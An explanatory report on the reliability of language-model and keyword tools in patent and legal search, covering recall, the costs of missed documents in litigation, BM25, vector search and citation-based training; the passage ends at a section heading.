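# Language Models in Legal and Patent Search: Reliability and the Risk of Missed Documents

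## The searches lawyers and patent professionals make, and how a search is scored

Legal and patent search means finding, in very large collections, the documents that decide a legal question. These may be earlier publications that show an invention is not new, patents that a planned product would infringe, court decisions on a disputed point, or emails that one side in a lawsuit has to give the other. Patent examiners, professional searchers and lawyers do this work. For decades they mostly matched words and browsed the technical classes into which patent offices sort patents. Language models now do part of the work.

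A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict missing or following words. This training also enables it to compare passages by meaning, answer questions about them and write. A search can use a language model in three ways. To rank documents, the model turns the query and every document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the software puts the documents closest to the query first. The model can also read documents one at a time and judge whether each is relevant. Or it can run the search itself, writing queries, looking at the results and deciding what to try next and when to stop. Many products combine these methods, so a search can miss a relevant document at more than one stage.

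### The main searches

In the table below, a claim is a numbered sentence in a patent that defines what the patent covers, and prior art is what was public before a patent application's filing date.

| Search | Where the searcher looks | What counts as relevant | One document or all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Patents and all other literature, worldwide | Prior art that discloses everything in the claim | One defeats the claim |
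| Validity | The same, for a patent already in force | The same | One defeats the claim |
| Patent clearance | Claims of live patents and published applications in the countries of sale | A claim that covers the planned product | All |
| Trademark clearance | Trademark registers, company names, names in use in trade | A name that buyers could confuse with the planned one | All |
| Case-law research | Court decisions | A decision that binds or may persuade the court | Sometimes one, plus anything that overrules or contradicts it |
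| Document review | One party's own files | A document that answers the other side's request (a "responsive" document) | All that a reasonable effort can find |

The Intellectual Property Owners Association's *Patent Search Primer* (2010), a guide by working searchers, uses a mousetrap as its running example. A company that wants to know whether it can patent a new trap searches everything ever published, in full text, with no limit on age. If it wants to know whether it can sell the trap, it searches the claims of unexpired patents and pending published applications in every country where it expects to make, use or sell the product. This is called a clearance or freedom-to-operate search. A patent from 1950 could defeat the company's own application, but it could not block sales because it has expired. Even if the company gets its patent, it may still need someone else's permission to build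 the trap.

After an office has granted a patent, a validity search checks again whether the invention was new, usually because the patent blocks something another party wants to do. Mailänder (2016), in *Overview of Patent Databases and Search Methodologies*, a set of training slides from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO, a United Nations agency), treats it as a novelty search that is simpler in one way, because the claims no longer change and the searcher need not guess what the applicant might claim next.

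The test of relevance is different outside patents. In a trademark clearance search, a name is relevant if buyers are likely to confuse it with the proposed one, so a name that is spelled differently but sounds the same can matter, and one such name can block a brand. In case-law research, a single controlling decision may settle the point, but only if no later court has overruled it, and checking that takes another search. In document review, the other side's request determines which documents are relevant, and the other side cannot look through the files to check the result.

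### Claims and the all-elements rule

Slides from the US patent office (USPTO) describe a claim as a single sentence. Together, a patent's claims define the invention and what the owner can enforce. Lawyers break each claim into elements, and a product infringes the claim only if it has every element.

Suppose a claim covers "a mousetrap comprising a base, a spring, a bait cup and a lid". A trap with no lid does not infringe, but one with all four parts and a counter for the catch does, because "comprising" leaves the list open. WIPO's *Identifying Inventions in the Public Domain* (2020) gives the example of an inventor who attaches a column of activated charcoal to a patented water filter. The inventor will probably still need permission from the filter's patent owner, even though the new system does more than the old one.

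In *Limelight Networks v. Akamai Technologies* (2014), the US Supreme Court restated the rule that a patented method is infringed only if all its steps take place. A close substitute for an element can count as that element, but the Court held in *Warner-Jenkinson v. Hilton Davis* (1997) that judges must test this element by element and may not compare the patented and accused products as wholes.

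The rule means that a searcher can't reliably judge from a patent's subject whether it could block a product. A patent on a nearly identical trap does not block the planned trap if all its claims require a lid that the planned trap lacks. A patent on a type of spring, filed by a maker of door hinges, may block the whole product. Chikkamath, Andersson and Endres (2026), in *Evaluating Prior Art Search with Large Language Models*, make the related point that relevance in a prior art search depends on legal and technical criteria, which do not always match similarity of topic or wording.

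Several patents can also cover one product. WIPO's example is a chemical made by mixing two patented ingredients under a patented process. The inventor has a patent on the chemical but may still need permission from the owners of the three earlier patents. A search that finds only two of those three has not cleared the product, and the third can block the launch. Even a search that finds every published patent cannot find the most recent applications, since offices that publish applications usually do so about 18 months after filing.

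The same comparison with earlier documents decides whether a claim is novel. Under the US examination rules set out in the USPTO's *Detailed Discussion of AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(a) and (b)*, a single document defeats a claim if it discloses every element, arranged as in the claim, and lets a skilled person make the invention without undue experimentation. If no single document does this, an examiner can combine several to argue that the invention was obvious. Mailänder advises searchers to look for the fullest match first, because a document with three of four features, plus another with the missing one, is better than three documents with the features spread among them.

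Mailänder concludes that a novelty search does not have to find every relevant document, because one is enough to show that the invention is not new. That is right when the searcher finds one, but when the search finds none, the belief that the invention is new depends on the search having missed nothing relevant, much as the result of a clearance search does.

### Recall, precision and losses along a chain

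Recall is the share of all relevant documents that a search finds. Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant. A false negative is a relevant document that the search misses or wrongly rejects.

Mailänder's example has a database with eight relevant documents. Query A returns seven documents, five of them relevant, so its precision is 5/7, or 71%, and its recall is 5/8, or 63%. The three relevant documents it misses are false negatives. Query B, which is broader, returns 23 documents, seven of them relevant, for a precision of 30% and a recall of 88%, with one false negative. The person who runs query B reads 16 irrelevant documents and gets two more relevant ones than query A returns. The extra reading is well worth it for a clearance search, but not for a casual question.

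Most current tools return a ranked list, which users rarely read to the end. Recall at k is the share of all relevant documents that are in the first k results. Query B has eight relevant documents, and the tool found seven of them. If four of those seven are in the top ten, recall at 10 is 4/8, or 50%, and someone who stops reading there misses the other three that the tool found.

Whether a given recall is good enough depends on whether the search needs one relevant document or all of them. Suppose a tool with 80% recall searches for three relevant documents, and its misses are independent. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%, while the chance of finding all three is 0.8³, or about 51%. The tool would therefore almost certainly succeed in a validity search, where one document can be enough, but would fail about half the time in a clearance search, which needs all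 three.

Recall also shrinks when one step feeds another. Suppose a first filter keeps 80% of the relevant documents, and a reader, human or machine, then keeps 80% of the relevant ones that reach it. Of 100 relevant documents, 80 survive the filter and 64 survive the reader. In general

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

where each r is the share of the relevant documents arriving at a step that the step passes on. No later step can bring back what an earlier one dropped. To end with 90% after two equal steps, each has to keep about 95%.

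A vendor's test of each component on its own does not quite supply these numbers, because the relevant documents that survive the filter may be easier than average, and the reader would then do better on them than on relevant documents in general. Searches can also be run side by side instead of in sequence, with their results pooled. Two independent searches with 80% recall each would together miss only 4% of the relevant documents. In practice, two tools tend to miss the same oddly worded documents, so the gain is smaller.

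Precision is easy to compute because the searcher can read the results. Computing recall requires the total number of relevant documents, including those nobody has found, which is why Mailänder calls it "rather a theoretical concept". Reviewers in lawsuits estimate recall partly by sampling the documents they have set aside as not relevant and measuring the elusion rate, the share of those documents that are actually relevant.

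### The STAIRS study

Blair and Maron (1985) made the best-known attempt to measure recall on a real legal collection, reported in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*. They tested STAIRS, an IBM product that stored the full text of documents and found those containing given words, alone or in combination. The database held just under 40,000 documents, roughly 350,000 pages, assembled for the defence in a large corporate lawsuit. In *STAIRS Redux* (1996), Blair identified the lawsuit as a $237 million dispute over the building of the Bay Area Rapid Transit system around San Francisco.

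The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew both the case and the software turned the requests into queries and sent back copies of what they found. The lawyers graded each document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for as many further rounds as they liked. They had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents to defend the case. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results were satisfactory, meaning that the lawyer believed the search had found at least that share.

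Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents in the database were relevant, so a random sample would have found almost none. They instead sampled parts of the database where missed documents were likely to be common. For example, if a successful query had required four terms, they sampled documents that contained three of the terms but not the fourth. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that the documents came from outside their search results. Blair and Maron did not count relevant documents elsewhere in the database, so each recall figure is an upper limit.

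The researchers scored 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their sampling and look for bias. Average precision was 79%, and average recall was 20%, ranging from 2.8% to 78.7%. Only one of the 40 requests reached the 75% recall that the lawyers believed they were getting. When a lawyer personally redid five of the paralegals' searches, the lawyer's mean recall was 15.2% and the paralegals' was 10.7%, but with so few searches the difference was not statistically significant.

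Many documents were missed because their wording differed from the search terms. The lawyers wanted everything about a certain accident, and the paralegals searched for "accident" together with the relevant names. People involved wrote of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty", and the minutes of one meeting opened with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. A device called "trap correction" appeared in other documents as the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". The researchers spent more than 40 hours tracing these names and stopped because they ran out of time.

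Joining several terms in one query also lowers recall. A single common word could return over 10,000 documents, so searchers added terms until the list was short enough to read. The search then finds a relevant document only if the searcher thinks of every term and the document contains them all. Blair and Maron illustrate this with assumed probabilities. If the searcher has chances of 0.6 and 0.5 of picking two terms, and a relevant document has chances of 0.7 and 0.6 of containing them, expected recall is 12.6%. With five terms and all ten probabilities at 0.7, it is less than 3%. The calculation assumes that words occur independently, which they do not, but queries with four or five joined terms were not uncommon in the test.

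The 20% figure comes from one lawsuit, two lawyers and a word-matching system from around 1980, so it shouldn't be read as the recall of any current tool. It also doesn't measure document review, since the lawyers were searching their own side's database to build a defence. According to Blair, IBM claimed recall of 80 to 90% based on internal studies. Gerard Salton, a leading researcher in the field, argued in 1986 that recall of around 20% was typical of working systems and even rather good. If he was right, STAIRS should be judged less harshly, but the lawyers were still mistaken about their own results.

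The lawyers made that mistake even though they had worked on the case from the beginning and, when Blair and Maron sent them the same documents again months later, judged relevance almost perfectly consistently. But being able to recognise an important document is different from remembering that it exists, and nobody could remember 350,000 pages. The lawyers saw the search results, about four in five of which were relevant. Blair connects this with what the information scientist Don Swanson had called the "fallacy of abundance" in 1960, in which finding a lot on a subject creates the impression that little remains hidden. On one of the 40 requests, every document the lawyer received was relevant, but the search had missed at least 97% of the relevant documents in the database.

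## What a missed document costs

The consequences of missing a document depend partly on who else knows about it. In a clearance search, the owner of a missed patent or trademark knows that it exists and can sue. In a validity search, perhaps nobody knows about the missed document, and the searcher loses a defence without learning that it was available.

### Patent clearance

In the United States, a company that makes, uses or sells a patented invention without permission infringes the patent even if it didn't know the patent existed, a rule called strict liability. The owner can ask a court to stop the infringement and award damages of at least a reasonable royalty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011). A company that searched carefully and missed the patent therefore owes the same basic damages as one that never searched.

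A lawsuit over deep fryers shows what can follow from a missed patent. The French company SEB obtained a US patent in 1991 on a fryer with a cheap plastic outer shell that stays cool. In 1997 the US company Sunbeam asked a Hong Kong manufacturer, Pentalpha, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent number, and copied everything but the styling. It then hired a US patent lawyer to check that it could sell the copy. The lawyer did not find SEB's patent. Judge Rader (2010) recounts in the appeal court's opinion, *SEB SA v. Montgomery Ward & Co., Inc*, that the lawyer analysed 26 other patents and concluded that the fryer infringed none of them.

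SEB sued Sunbeam in March 1998, and Sunbeam settled for $2 million. Pentalpha kept selling the fryer to two other companies, so SEB sued Pentalpha as well and won a preliminary injunction, an order to stop selling it until trial. Pentalpha redesigned the fryer, replacing the ring between the pan and the shell with six separate blocks. In 2001 the court extended the order to the new version because it found that the blocks were probably close enough to the ring to count as the same element. In 2006 a jury set the royalty at $4.65 million. The trial court deducted Sunbeam's $2 million and entered judgment for $4,878,341, of which more than $2 million was presumably interest.

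The miss wasn't an honest one, though, because Pentalpha hadn't told its lawyer that it had copied an SEB fryer. Anyone who knew that would have started with SEB's own patents. When the case reached the Supreme Court in 2011, eight of the nine justices agreed that the jury had enough evidence to find Pentalpha "willfully blind", meaning that it believed SEB had very probably patented the fryer and took deliberate steps to avoid finding out. The finding mattered only to the charge that Pentalpha had induced its customers to infringe, which requires knowledge of the patent. Pentalpha was liable for its own infringing sales whether or not it knew about the patent.

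The sums can be far larger. Kodak began selling instant cameras and film in 1976. In October 1985 a federal judge ruled that it had infringed seven Polaroid patents and ordered it to stop making and selling the products the following January. Kodak told the court that this would eliminate hundreds of jobs and idle $200 million worth of equipment (Los Angeles Times, 1986). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Polaroid Wins $909 Million From Kodak* (1990), the award included nearly $250 million for Polaroid's lost profits, and the rest was royalties and interest. A few months later, the Los Angeles Times' *Polaroid Files Appeal Notice* (1991) gave the award as $873 million. Polaroidland's *Instant Artifact* (2013) puts the final settlement at $925 million. After a class action, Kodak also had to buy back the cameras for which it could no longer supply film.

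Kodak had found the patents. *Kodak's View*, a chapter of Ronald Fierstein's history of the dispute, describes eight years of study before the launch. Kodak reviewed 200 to 250 Polaroid patents and obtained written opinions that 67 key ones were invalid or not infringed. The case is therefore evidence of the losses a blocking patent can cause, whether a company overlooks it or misjudges it. US courts have ordered infringers out of a market less readily since *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). In that case, the Supreme Court required a patent owner seeking such an order to show, among other things, that money would not be an adequate remedy. An owner that competes with the infringer, as Polaroid did, usually finds this easier to show than one that only sells licences.

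A missed document also costs more the later it is found. Before a company has paid for tooling or clinical trials, it can change the design fairly cheaply, and the patent owner can't charge much more for a licence than the change would cost. After launch, changing the design means scrapping stock and stopping sales, so the owner can charge more. *Pharma Patent Searches Need Upgrade to Match Modern Innovations* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), by Sanandan Malhotra, a patent lawyer at the drug maker Novo Nordisk, reports that owners of drug patents often time their claims to coincide with regulatory milestones or an expected launch. Even an arguable claim can then delay the product.

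### Trademark clearance

Courts weigh several factors together to judge whether a new name is likely to confuse buyers about who makes or stands behind the goods. These include how alike the names look and sound, what they mean, how closely related the goods are, how well known the earlier name is, and how much care buyers take. Unlike a patent claim, the test has no list of elements that must all be present. Identical names can coexist on tractors and lipstick, but the names of rival soft drinks may conflict even if they are spelled differently. This makes it hard to say where a trademark search should stop.

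In the United States, a business can acquire rights in a name by using it in trade, without registering it. Even a perfect search of the register can therefore miss a name that another business has rights in. In 1974 the tyre maker Goodyear chose "Bigfoot" for a national advertising campaign and hired a search firm, which found no conflicting trademark. A much smaller company, Big O Tire Dealers, was already selling "Big Foot" tyres. Goodyear learned of them about three weeks before the campaign began but went ahead with it.

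A jury awarded Big O $2.8 million in compensation and $16.8 million in punitive damages, but the appeal court cut both in *Big O Tire Dealers v. Goodyear* (1977). Its method is one way to estimate the damages from a confusing name. The court started with the campaign's cost, about $9.7 million, and took 28% of it because Big O did business in 14 of the 50 states. It awarded a quarter of that amount, $678,302, for advertising to correct the confusion, and six times as much in punitive damages. The search had missed the name, but Goodyear knew about it by the time of the launch, so the punitive damages were for what Goodyear did after it found out.

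Most disputes over names end more quietly, with the company picking another name and paying for new packaging, signs, web addresses and advertising. The product can usually stay on sale, so a missed trademark is easier to recover from than a missed patent. But the company can't recover the recognition it paid to build for the old name, so the cost grows with every month that name is in use.

### Lost defences and lost arguments

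A company accused of infringement usually argues that the patent is invalid. Freilich (2023) reports in *Patents' New Salience* that courts find granted patents invalid about half the time. If a validity search misses the one publication that would have invalidated the patent, the company pays for infringing it. An earlier publication disclosing everything in SEB's claim would have saved Pentalpha nearly $5 million.

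In the earlier example, a search with 80% recall had a 99% chance of finding at least one of three relevant documents. A validity search often has fewer than three to find. A patent examiner has already searched and granted the patent, so the documents that could still defeat it are likely to be few and hard to find. If there is only one, a tool with 80% recall misses it one time in five, and recall on obscure documents may well be lower.

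A second search can sometimes repair the damage, but US law limits when it can. A company can challenge a patent before the patent office through inter partes review. If the office issues a final decision upholding a patent claim, the company cannot later argue in court any ground against that claim that it "reasonably could have raised" in the review. In *Ironburg Inventions v. Valve* (2023), the federal appeal court for patents held that this includes grounds that a skilled searcher would have been expected to discover through a diligent search. Missing an easily found document can therefore do more harm than missing an obscure one, because the company may lose the right to use the first in court but can still use the second if someone later finds it.

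In case-law research, the missing decision is public, so the opposing lawyer or the judge may supply it. If neither does, a party can lose a case it should have won. In *Elder v. Holloway* (1994), Idaho police officers had surrounded a man's house and ordered him out without a warrant. The officers were immune from suit unless earlier decisions had clearly established that this was unlawful. Nobody had found a relevant ruling from the region's own appeal court, so the trial judge ruled for the officers. The appeal court noticed the ruling but refused to consider it because the man's lawyers had not cited it at trial. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that the appeal court must consider all relevant precedents, including those that everyone had overlooked at trial.

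Evidence missed at trial can seldom be added on appeal, because appeal courts generally work from the facts put before the trial court. In document review, a missed document first harms the other side, which never receives the evidence, but a court may also penalise the party that failed to hand it over.

### The chance of missing at least one

The earlier calculation for three documents extends to any number. If k patents block a product, and a search with recall R finds or misses each one independently, the chance of finding them all is R multiplied by itself k times, so

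P(at least one missed) = 1 − R^k

| Recall | 1 blocking patent | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 48.8% | 67% | 89% |
| 90% | 10% | 27.1% | 41% | 65% |
| 95% | 5% | 14.3% | 23% | 40% |
| 99% | 1% | 3.0% | 5% | 10% |

If there are five blocking patents, a search with 90% recall has a 41% chance of missing at least one. Reducing that chance to 5% requires a recall of about 99%.

The same formula can help a company decide how much to spend on a search. In this invented example, three patents cover a planned product, and the company can pay for a more thorough search that raises recall from 80% to 90%. Learning about a blocking patent too late costs the company an expected $500,000 more than learning about it in time. That figure could come from a 1-in-20 chance that the patent's owner enforces it, multiplied by a resulting loss of $10 million.

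Better recall cuts the chance of a miss from 48.8% to 27.1%. That reduction of 21.7 percentage points is worth 0.217 × $500,000, or about $108,500, and the company should pay for the better search if it costs less than that. Raising recall again, from 90% to 95%, would be worth only about $64,000 more. If the company thinks there is an even chance that no patent covers the product, it should halve both figures.

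The weakest assumption here is that misses are independent, because they tend to cluster. If all three patents use the same unusual word for the same part, a searcher who doesn't think of that word may miss all three. In the extreme case, the search either finds all three or misses all three. The chance of a miss is then 20% with the weaker search and 10% with the better one, and the better search is worth $50,000.

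That calculation treats missing three patents as no worse than missing one, which is reasonable if a single injunction would end the product. If each missed patent brings its own royalty or lawsuit, the company should instead count the expected number of misses. That number falls from 0.6 to 0.3, which is worth $150,000 at $500,000 per patent. Clustering doesn't change the expected number, because clustered misses happen in fewer searches but there are more of them in each.

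### Applications that nobody can search yet

Some blocking patents cannot appear in any search because offices wait 18 months before publishing applications. In the United States the delay can be longer, because an applicant who does not plan to file abroad can ask the office to keep an application secret until grant. If a technical field receives 200 relevant applications a year, about 300 are unpublished at any given time, and better search tools will not find them.

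Unpublished applications reduce recall in the same way as any other step that loses documents. Suppose one in ten of the applications and patents that will eventually block a product is still unpublished. A search that finds 90% of the published ones then finds only 81% of the total. With three blocking patents, the chance of missing at least one rises from 27% to 47%.

A patent application cannot block a product until a patent office grants it, but by then the product may be on sale. The usual remedy is to repeat the search. By 18 months after launch, nearly all the applications filed before the launch have been published. Applications filed later are less of a threat because the product is now prior art, and an applicant cannot validly claim what is already public.

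An important exception arises when an applicant still has an older application pending. The applicant can often file a further one that keeps the original date, and can write its claims with a competitor's product in mind, provided the original text supports them. Bloomberg Government describes a related problem in drug development, where AI-related applications may stay pending for a long time while their claims change substantially. A searcher may read such an application and correctly decide that its claims do not cover a product, but the claims the patent office finally grants may cover it.

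### Knowledge of a patent and enhanced damages

The calculations so far favour searching more. But US patent law gives companies a reason not to search, because a company may have to pay more for infringing a patent it knew about.

Section 284 of the US Patent Act lets a court raise damages to as much as three times the original amount. In *Halo Electronics v. Pulse Electronics* (2016), the Supreme Court rejected the previous test, under which an infringer could escape these enhanced damages if its lawyers came up with a reasonable defence at trial, even one that nobody had thought of when the infringement took place. The Court held that courts should judge infringers by what they knew at the time, and should generally reserve enhanced damages for egregious cases, typically of wilful misconduct. In one of the two disputes before the Court, over a surgical device, the trial judge had tripled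 damages of about $76 million to more than $228 million, after testimony that the infringer had all but told its designers to copy a rival's products.

Justice Breyer wrote, in a concurring opinion that two other justices joined, that a court may not award enhanced damages, such as triple damages, simply because the infringer knew about the patent. He also noted estimates that a lawyer's opinion on a single patent can cost up to $100,000, which many small firms cannot afford. Section 298 of Title 35 of the U.S. Code offers some protection by barring patent owners from using an infringer's failure to get legal advice as proof that the infringement was wilful. But Law360's *Section 298's Impact On Evidence At Patent Trials Thus Far* (2016) found that courts had applied the section differently.

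Suppose ordinary damages for a product would be $1 million. A company owes that amount whether it never searched or searched and missed the patent. A company that found the patent and redesigned the product pays for the redesign. One that found the patent and copied the invention anyway, with no reason to doubt the patent, could owe $3 million. Searching therefore adds to the risk of enhanced damages only for patents that the company finds and then handles badly. Kodak had studied Polaroid's patents for years, and Polaroid asked for $12 billion in tripled damages. Polaroid got $909 million, and Kodak's chief executive called the decision "a confirmation of our good faith".

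Many companies tell their engineers not to read patents, but this doesn't fully protect them, because courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge. Under the US Supreme Court's test, a company must believe that the patent very probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. US trial courts have disagreed about whether a general policy of not reading patents can help to meet that test. It is also unclear whether a company knows about a patent that its search software ranked 300th if nobody read that far.

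### The case for ignoring patents

The legal scholar Lemley (2007) observed in *Ignoring Patents* that researchers and companies simply ignore patents at every stage in industries whose products combine many patented components, such as information technology. Lemley thought this might be what keeps the patent system from crushing innovation in those industries, though it was hardly the best solution. Tushnet (2007) recorded in notes on a talk Lemley gave that year that companies do not search before making products, except possibly in pharmaceuticals.

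Mulligan and Lee (2012), in *Scaling the Patent System*, argue that companies ignore patents because finding the relevant ones costs too much. A chemist can look up patents by molecular formula, and a corkscrew maker could read all 301 US corkscrew patents from the previous two decades in about eight weeks. Software patents have no such index, and there are far more of them. Mulligan and Lee count 600,000 US firms that write software and 40,000 new software patents a year, or 24 billion pairs to compare. At ten minutes a pair, the work would cost $400 billion a year and take 2 million full-time lawyers, while the country had about 40,000 registered patent attorneys and agents.

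Sichelman (2015), in *Are There Too Many Patents to Search?*, a reply by a law professor who had run a software company, calls that figure ridiculous. Sichelman estimates that only about 60,000 companies face any real exposure, and that a sensible search leaves each with about 5,000 new patents a year to consider, at an average of 12 minutes each. After subtracting the 30% that a company has already licensed, could easily license or can otherwise set aside, Sichelman arrives at 700 hours, or $140,000, per company per year. Some companies were also already reviewing patents. A 2008 survey that Sichelman helped to run found that about 25% of software start-ups did so regularly, compared with 65 to 75% of start-ups in other fields.

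The two estimates differ mostly because of what each leaves out. Sichelman's searches discard 90% of the new patents before anyone reads them, and readers then spend about six minutes on most of the rest. Either step can drop a blocking patent, and Sichelman's estimate doesn't include the cost of that. The estimate would be convincing if we knew the dropped patents were harmless, but we have no way to know.

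Sichelman concedes that for many companies a broad search is still not worth the time, and the reply's figures support this. It estimates that software patent suits have about 1,000 defendants a year, or one in 60 of the exposed companies. Even if searching prevented every suit, spending $140,000 a year on it would pay off only if the average suit cost more than $8.4 million. Tushnet's notes put legal fees for a patent case at $4.5 million, win or lose. However, Sichelman guessed that automation would cut the cost of clearance by 75% or more within a decade or two. A 75% cut would reduce the annual cost to $35,000 and the break-even point to $2.1 million per suit, making it much harder to justify ignoring patents on grounds of cost. The comparison leaves out settlements made before anyone sues, which would strengthen the case for searching.

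Freilich, whose earlier blog post prompted Sichelman's reply, considers what would happen if that cheap search arrived. One of her examples is software that plans how to make a chemical while avoiding steps that others have patented. It found unpatented routes to three drugs, including the diabetes treatment sitagliptin, although one of the developers had doubted that any were left. The software avoids every patent in its database, but in the published examples it did not check whether the patents were valid or whether their owners were likely to sue. A chemist may therefore take a longer and more expensive route than necessary, or give up a project that nobody would have challenged.

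Freilich points out that the patent system relies on companies ignoring patents. Examiners spend relatively little time on each application and grant many invalid patents. Scholars have defended this practice by arguing that most patents never affect anyone. If software makes companies avoid every patent, the examiners' mistakes will begin to have consequences. With cheap search, companies would miss fewer patents that could block them, but they would also obey more patents they could safely have ignored.

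The cost of enforcing patents is falling too. Freilich describes a programme that Amazon launched in 2019, in which an outside lawyer decides whether a product sold on its site infringes a patent. Each side pays $4,000, the process takes a few months, and the winner gets the money back. If the seller loses, Amazon removes the seller's products. The seller cannot argue that the patent is invalid unless a court or agency has already found it invalid, so the validity search that could have rescued Pentalpha would be of little use. For such a seller, the chance that the owner of a missed patent will enforce it may be well above the 1 in 20 assumed earlier.

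## How keyword and vector search find candidate documents

A patent collection holds too many documents for a person or a language model to read them all for each question. Search software therefore first selects candidates, usually a few hundred, and the person or model works only with those. The software selects them by matching words, by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), or by doing both and merging the results.

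### Boolean search

In a Boolean search, the searcher writes a condition that a document must satisfy. For the mousetrap, it might be (mousetrap OR "rodent trap") AND spring AND (lid OR cover). The software keeps an index that lists the documents containing each word. It merges the document lists for words joined by OR, keeps only the documents common to both sides of an AND, and removes those that match a NOT. Most patent databases also accept word stems (trap* finds "traps" and "trapping"), limits on the distance between words ("spring" within five words of "bait"), and classification codes.

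A Boolean search returns the same documents each time the same query is run on the same collection, and anyone can work out why a particular document is missing. But each term added with AND can exclude relevant documents that use different words, as happened in the STAIRS searches. The problem is worse with patents because drafters may define their own terms. A drafter who wants a broad claim writes "resilient member" instead of "spring" and "animal-capturing apparatus" instead of "trap", and an applicant who doesn't want competitors to find the patent has a reason to choose even more unusual terms.

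The NOT operator can exclude relevant documents. For example, a searcher who wants traps without springs and types NOT spring will miss a patent that explains why "no spring is needed".

### BM25

BM25, a formula from the 1990s, ranks documents instead of only accepting or rejecting them. For each query word, it takes the word's rarity in the collection and multiplies it by a measure of how often the word occurs in the document. The document's score is the sum over all the query words:

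score = sum of: rarity × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and L is the document's length divided by the average length. The constants k and b are typically about 1.2 and 0.75.

A word's rarity weight is roughly the natural logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million patents, a word found in 100 of them gets a weight of about 9.2, and a word found in half of them gets 0.7. Each repetition of a word within a document adds less to the score than the one before. In a document of average length, one occurrence multiplies the rarity weight by 1, two occurrences multiply it by 1.4, and ten multiply it by 2. The multiplier never exceeds 2.2. In a document twice the average length, one occurrence multiplies the weight by only 0.7, because a longer document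 is more likely to contain any given word by chance.

BM25 can still rank a document highly when it lacks one of the query words, whereas a query that joins the words with AND would exclude it. But a synonym of a query word adds nothing to a document's BM25 score. Weller, Boratko and colleagues tested the effect of synonyms in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025), using 46 short texts that list things people like. When they replaced the things with synonyms ("glasses" became "spectacles"), BM25's score on the test fell by more than 89%, while that of Qwen3, a leading embedding model, fell by 39%.

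Word matching also depends on knowing where each word begins and ends, which is hard in Japanese because it is written without spaces. In a March 2026 study, *Claim-Wise Interaction Modeling with Hybrid Context and Domain-Adaptive Dictionary*, Zhang, Tarutani and colleagues searched about 4 million Japanese patents with BM25. When the query words came from a dictionary based on patent class names, the top 100 results contained 14% of the documents that matched the main claim. A dictionary of compound technical terms raised that to 20%.

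### Vector search

Vector search ranks documents by their embeddings. *Comparing Complex Concepts with Transformers* (Blume, Heidari and Hewel, 2024) describes a vector search system for patents that follows typical steps.

The software splits each document into chunks because a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. In this system, a chunk holds at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and always starts at the beginning of a paragraph. A patent application yields about 20 chunks, and the model computes one embedding for each. The system stored 3.5 million applications as about 70 million embeddings. Blume and colleagues estimate that covering every invention with a patent document in English would take 1.4 billion embeddings.

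The model also turns each query into a vector, and the software measures how closely that vector points in the same direction as each chunk's vector, usually with cosine similarity. To calculate it, the software multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the two vectors' lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (5, 0), it is 0.6. Real embeddings have from a few hundred to about 4,000 numbers. Each document in this system gets the score of its closest chunk.

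Comparing the query with every stored vector would be slow, so large systems use approximate nearest-neighbour search. This method organises the vectors in advance so that the software checks only the promising parts of the collection. Here it returned the 5,000 nearest chunks in a small fraction of a second, but it can also skip a close chunk, and the user has no way to notice.

Splitting a patent into chunks also loses information. If the patent describes a claim's base and spring in its twelfth paragraph and the lid in its ninetieth, no single chunk matches the whole claim. Without splitting, the model doesn't process text past its limit. Several patent models accept only 512 tokens, enough for an abstract and some claims but not for a description that runs to dozens of pages. The query can also be too long. When a claim exceeded the limit, Blume and colleagues kept only its last elements.

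### Training on examiner citations

A language model fresh from its general training doesn't know which kind of similarity matters to a patent examiner. It may find two claims alike because both begin "A method comprising the following steps". Developers correct this with contrastive training, in which they show the model a query, a document that belongs with it and some that don't, and adjust the model so that the right document's embedding moves closer to the query and the others move away. A common version minimises this quantity:

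loss = −log( e^(s₊/t) / sum of e^(s/t) over all the documents shown )

In this formula, s is a document's similarity to the query, s₊ is the right document's similarity, and t is a small constant. Suppose the right document scores 0.8, the only wrong one scores 0.7, and t is 0.1. The fraction is then 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If training moves the scores to 0.9 and 0.5, the fraction rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to 0.02.

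Patent examiners' citations provide millions of training examples, since each one links an application to an earlier document that an expert thought relevant. PaECTER (2024) started from a patent version of Google's BERT language model and trained it on sets of three documents: a patent, one the examiner cited and one the examiner didn't. SEARCHFORMER (2023), from the European Patent Office (EPO), learned from claims paired with the passages that examiners had cited as destroying the claims' novelty. Patembed (2025) is a family of models with 67 to 344 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It starts from the same version of BERT as PaECTER, but its developers trained it for a range of patent tasks as well as citation search.

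How much a model learns from this training depends on the wrong answers it sees. EPO examiners mark a document "X" if it defeats a claim and "A" if it is only relevant background. Blume and colleagues built 171,323 training examples in which the model had to place a chunk from an X document closer to the claim than a chunk from an A document. They also added examples in which the A chunk was the right answer and the wrong answer came from an X document cited against a different claim. Without these examples, the model might have learned only what X documents generally look like.

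Afterwards the model could tell an X document from a random one 99.6% of the time, but an X from an A only 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. SEARCHFORMER's published figures are 98% and 54%, though that test used single paragraphs, which seldom contain a whole claim. The labels are also imperfect, because applicants sometimes persuade the examiner that an X document doesn't defeat the claim. Even so, the large gap between the two tasks shows that these models had learned to find documents on the right subject, but had learned much less about whether a document contains every element of the claim.

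### Blurred elements and broad claims

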